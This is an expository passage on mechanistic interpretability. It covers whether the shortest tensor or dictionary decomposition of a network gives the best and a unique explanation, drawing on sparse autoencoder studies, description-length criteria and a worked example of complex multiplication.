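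These results are experimental. No theorem guarantees that training reaches the best decomposition, and there seems to be no proof that finding it is NP-hard. The hardness of tensor rank doesn't transfer directly, because each weight matrix has only two indices and the methods don't minimise the total number of pieces. Dictionary learning is a more similar problem. Its goal is to find a set of directions such that each data point can be described using only a few of them. Andreas Tillmann proved in 2015 that this is NP-hard in general. Tests on toy models with known answers show that the methods can work, but no such test exists for a language model.

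### Interactions in a fixed basis

Input-interaction methods explain a model's answer to one prompt by masking some of the words and recording how the answer changes. In *SPEX* (2025), Kang, Butler and colleagues do this for prompts with about a thousand words or other input features, whereas earlier interaction methods could handle only about twenty.

Give each word a variable that is −1 if the word is present and +1 if it is masked. Any function of the masks is then a sum of products of these variables, with one coefficient for each set of words. Suppose that a model's score is 1 for "good", −1 for "not good" and 0 whenever "good" is masked. With u for "not" and v for "good", the score is

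½u − ½uv.

Only two of the four possible coefficients are nonzero. A thousand words have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible coefficients, but if only a few matter, an algorithm can find them without trying them all:

1. Combine the scores for carefully chosen masks so that the coefficients fall into separate groups. In the example, averaging the score over v = 1 and v = −1 leaves ½u, and averaging v times the score leaves −½u.
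2. If a group contains a single product, change one word's variable at a time. The sign flips exactly when the word belongs to the product. If the products involve few words, error-correcting codes make it possible to identify them with far fewer changes.
3. Subtract the products found so far, and use what remains to separate groups that contained more than one.

Subtracting a correct product in step 3 leaves the others intact because the coefficients are unique and the products are perpendicular to one another, meaning that the product of any two different ones averages to zero over all masks. In a tensor decomposition, the possible terms form a continuum and overlap, so subtracting a term that looks good can increase the number of terms still needed. Even when the terms must come from a fixed list of vectors, finding the fewest is NP-hard if the vectors can overlap, as Balas Natarajan proved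 in 1995.

However, an explanation can be long in the fixed basis and short in another. A score that is 1 only when ten particular words are all present has 1,024 nonzero coefficients in the basis above, although one sentence describes it. Similarly, the product (a₁ + … + a₁₀₀)(b₁ + … + b₁₀₀) is a single rank-one term, but its tensor has 10,000 nonzero entries. Sparse methods are fast when the chosen basis suits the model. It often did in the *SPEX* experiments, where the interactions reproduced the models' outputs on long inputs up to 20 percent better than scores for single words.

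## Is the shortest decomposition the best explanation?

The difficulty of finding the fewest terms only matters if the fewest terms make the best explanation. They might, for two main reasons. Explanations should be concise, and a short list of terms compresses what the layer does. The shortest list is also often unique, so its terms would be a property of the function and wouldn't depend on who analyses it.

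### Explanations as compressed messages

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, made the compression argument for sparse autoencoders and their dictionaries of features. Suppose one person wants to send a model's internal activity to another. The sender transmits the dictionary once and then, for each token of text, the list of active features and their strengths. With D features in the dictionary, k active at a time and B bits for each strength, a token takes at most about

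k(B + log₂ D)

bits. Among all the dictionaries that reproduce the activity to within a chosen error, the best is the one with the shortest message. This is the minimum description length principle, a precise version of Occam's razor.

For GPT-2, an autoencoder with 25,000 features and 65 active at a time takes 1,405 bits per token, at seven bits per strength. Sending all 768 original activations takes 5,376 bits. One could also give every possible sequence of 128 tokens its own feature. Only one feature would then be active at a time, but by the formula, identifying it would take about 2,000 bits. (The paper gives 13,993, apparently because it multiplies by seven where the formula adds seven.) The comparison slightly favours the autoencoder, because it loses seven percent of the variance, but it still shows that maximum sparsity doesn't give the shortest message.

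The same researchers trained autoencoders of different widths on handwritten digits, all with the same reconstruction error. The shortest messages came from features that looked like pen strokes, which many digits can share. Features looked like small fragments or blurs when more of them were active at a time, and were close to whole digits from the dataset when fewer were active. This is some evidence that short descriptions are also readable, though it comes from one simple dataset and the researchers' own impression of the pictures.

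A sparser representation can take more bits to describe. Suppose two concepts each occur in 10 percent of inputs, independently of each other. A dictionary with one feature for each has 0.2 active features on average, and describing which features are active takes 0.94 bits. Adding a third feature for the combination, and using the other two only when a concept occurs alone, lowers the average to 0.19 but lengthens the description to 0.95 bits. A sparsity penalty therefore favours the third feature, while description length favours leaving it out. If the concepts instead occurred together in 8 percent of inputs, the third feature would be worth adding, because it would shorten the description to 0.69 bits.

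Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, extended the argument from a model's activity to its whole computation. They add up the lengths of three descriptions: how the components connect, what each component is, and how the components relate to concepts a person understands. Splitting a component into simpler ones shortens the second description but lengthens the first. A computer can measure the first two lengths, but the third depends on the reader. By their parsimony criterion, a shorter description of the model gives a shorter explanation only if it saves at least as much length as it adds to the third description.

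They also prove that compression always meets this criterion if the code gives shorter descriptions to models that are easier to interpret. The result depends almost entirely on that condition. Whether any practical code satisfies it is an empirical question, and counting rank-one terms is a very crude code.

### What the number of terms leaves out

Tensor rank counts every term as one, however complicated it is. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a term might multiply two particular inputs and add the result to one output. Identifying the two inputs and the output takes 36 bits, plus perhaps eight for the strength. Another term might involve every input and every output. Describing it takes 12,288 numbers, or about 98,000 bits at eight bits each, which is about as many as 2,200 simple terms need.

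Bits are also an imperfect measure of readability. The eigenvectors of the digit classifiers had hundreds of nonzero pixels, yet people could recognise the strokes in them at a glance. They could not have interpreted a vector of the same length with no familiar pattern.

Strassen's method shows that a decomposition with fewer terms can be harder to read. The top left entry of a product of two 2 × 2 matrices is a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁. Strassen's method computes it as m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇. When expanded, these four products contain twelve products of single entries, ten of which cancel. Strassen's seven products have 36 nonzero weights, compared with 24 for the eight schoolbook products. Someone who saw only Strassen's list would have to work through the cancellation to discover that the layer multiplies matrices.

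Ayonrinde and colleagues anticipate this problem for features by requiring that a person can understand each feature separately and combine the explanations by adding them up, a property they call independent additivity. The terms of a decomposition always add up numerically, but the role of m₁ in the top left entry can only be understood together with m₄, m₅ and m₇. The problem is worse in approximations whose huge terms nearly cancel.

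Dooms and Gauderis, who build bilinear autoencoders, object to low rank for a different reason. They argue that it is often too restrictive because neural representations typically use all their dimensions. They are criticizing methods such as the singular value decomposition, which keep only a few directions. A tensor decomposition can have more terms than dimensions, so the objection doesn't apply to it directly. But using all the dimensions does limit how short a faithful decomposition can be. Each hidden unit depends on at most two input directions, so a layer that responds to all 4,096 needs at least 2,048 units. A decomposition that long may still be useful if only a few terms matter for any one input, but then its usefulness comes from sparsity, and the total number of terms hardly matters.

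### Comparing the criteria on complex multiplication

The layer with outputs ac − bd and ad + bc is small enough to compare several explanations by hand. Besides the four schoolbook products, Gauss's three and the eight squares from the eigenvectors, there is a more balanced set of three products, which follows from a decomposition in *Fast structured matrix computations* (2016):

(√3a + b)(√3c + d), (√3a − b)(√3c − d) and bd.

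The first two products add up to 6ac + 2bd and differ by 2√3(ad + bc), so a little arithmetic gives both outputs. The last row of the table approximates the outputs with two products, bd and (b + εa)(d + εc).

| Decomposition | Terms | Nonzero weights | Active terms | Bits | Total size of terms | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook products | 4 | 12 | 1 | 38 | 4 | 0 |
| Gauss's products | 3 | 13 | 1.5 | 29 | 4.83 | 0 |
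| Balanced products | 3 | 15 | 2.25 | depends on precision | 4 | 0 |
| Squares | 8 | 24 | 6 | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Two products, ε = 0.01 | 2 | 9 | 1.25 | depends on precision | 200 | 25% |

"Active terms" is the average number of nonzero terms when one of a and b is nonzero and one of c and d is nonzero. The bit counts cover six weights per term, each −1, 0 or 1, but not the common factor of ¼ in the squares.

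By **term count**, the two exact sets of three products, Gauss's and the balanced one, tie for first, followed by the schoolbook products and then the squares. If errors didn't matter, the two-product approximation would rank first.

**Sparsity** favours the schoolbook products among the exact versions, in both nonzero weights and active terms. But when all four inputs are nonzero, four schoolbook products are active, compared with three of Gauss's.

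**Description length** is shorter for Gauss's products under this code, at 29 bits against 38 for the schoolbook products. Another code reverses the order by using four bits for each schoolbook product: one for a or b, one for c or d, one for the output and one for the sign. The whole schoolbook list then takes 16 bits, but this code cannot express sums such as a + b, which Gauss's products need. Listing all eight entries of the interaction tensor takes only 13 bits, so for a layer this small, no decomposition in the table is shorter than the full list of entries.

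**Faithfulness**, as scored by Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, is 1 for all four exact versions and 0.87 for the two-product approximation, so it rules out the approximation but does not separate the exact versions. Gauderis and colleagues also ask whether an explanation matches a model's internal steps. By that standard, the best description of a layer lists the products its hidden units compute, whether those are Gauss's or the schoolbook ones. The interaction tensor is the same in either case, so no method that starts from the tensor alone can tell which products the layer computes.

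Decompositions can also be judged by the total size of their terms. Dai and Lim show that this total controls how much an algorithm can amplify rounding errors, and that the smallest possible total here is 4. Gauss's products exceed 4, while the balanced products reach it with only three terms. But the balanced products are probably the hardest of the exact versions to read. Most people would choose the schoolbook products, even though a shorter list exists.

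### Is there a single explanation to find?

Uniqueness is a stronger reason to want a shortest decomposition. Under Kruskal's condition, two researchers who each find a shortest decomposition will have found the same terms, provided they agree on what counts as a term. Arefin and colleagues count either one untied unit or two tied ones for x₁² − x₂², and neither count is more correct. The guarantee also applies only to exact decompositions, while explanations of trained networks are nearly always approximate.

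Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a similar theorem for dictionaries. The theorem assumes that a model's activity consists of M basic features with at most K active at a time, that one can recover the features from the activity, and that inputs cover all combinations of features richly enough. Under these assumptions, no other exact dictionary has the same M and K, and any exact dictionary with fewer features must sometimes use at least 2K at once. Their example is a person who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree". Describing a tree on its own then takes a second word for the missing sidewalk. Dictionary size and sparsity together therefore single out one answer. The theorem does not show that real models have such features.

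Experiments with sparse autoencoders give mixed evidence. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved features between autoencoders of different sizes. These included eight for the same layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features. Some features from a larger autoencoder improved the reconstruction of a smaller one, so the smaller one was missing something. Of the 1,536 features in one autoencoder, 657 had no close match in the autoencoder half its size.

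They then trained another autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of a large dictionary. It explained 55 percent of the variance with 2,304 directions, using about four per feature. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into directions for science, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of the parts, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73 percent of the time. Features in large dictionaries are therefore often not basic units, but they are not simply sums of these parts either, since 45 percent of the variance remains unexplained.

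Sparse autoencoders can learn different features even when their dictionaries are the same size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, varying only the random seed. The autoencoders shared only 30 percent of their features.

Peng and colleagues found more agreement when they trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on two text embedding models. About 70 percent of the features in dictionaries with 4,096 features had matches in all five larger dictionaries. Pairs trained on different kinds of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their features, compared with at most 15 percent for principal component analysis, a standard matrix method. These results don't necessarily contradict the 30 percent figure, because the models were different and a small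 dictionary contains mostly common features, which have many possible matches in a larger one. Both sets of results would fit if common features were stable and the rest were not.

For circuits, the evidence against uniqueness is stronger, but it comes from tiny networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to enumerate every circuit, and they found 85 that gave the right answers on their own. The neurons in each of these circuits could be interpreted as logic gates in an average of 536 ways consistent with their activity, giving about 45,500 interpretations in total.

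They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network where each could be running. A place counted as a match only if intervening on an internal value changed the output as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matched algorithms and locations rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

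These counts probably overstate the problem for larger tasks. XOR has only four input cases, so the data rule out very few circuits, and some of the remaining circuits may differ only in unnecessary parts. Networks trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, though the number did not fall significantly further beyond four gates. A language model has to do far more with its neurons, which might allow fewer alternative explanations, but nobody has shown this.

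Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would solve the problem. In their experiments, simplicity did not single out one candidate, and they see little reason to reject a completely different explanation just because it has one more node. Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. One that correctly predicts what a network will do, or what will happen after an edit, can be useful even if others do equally well. Dooms and colleagues reach a similar position after finding that their autoencoders' overall maps agreed far better than their individual features. They suggest worrying less about which decomposition is true and asking which is interpretable among those that reconstruct about equally well.
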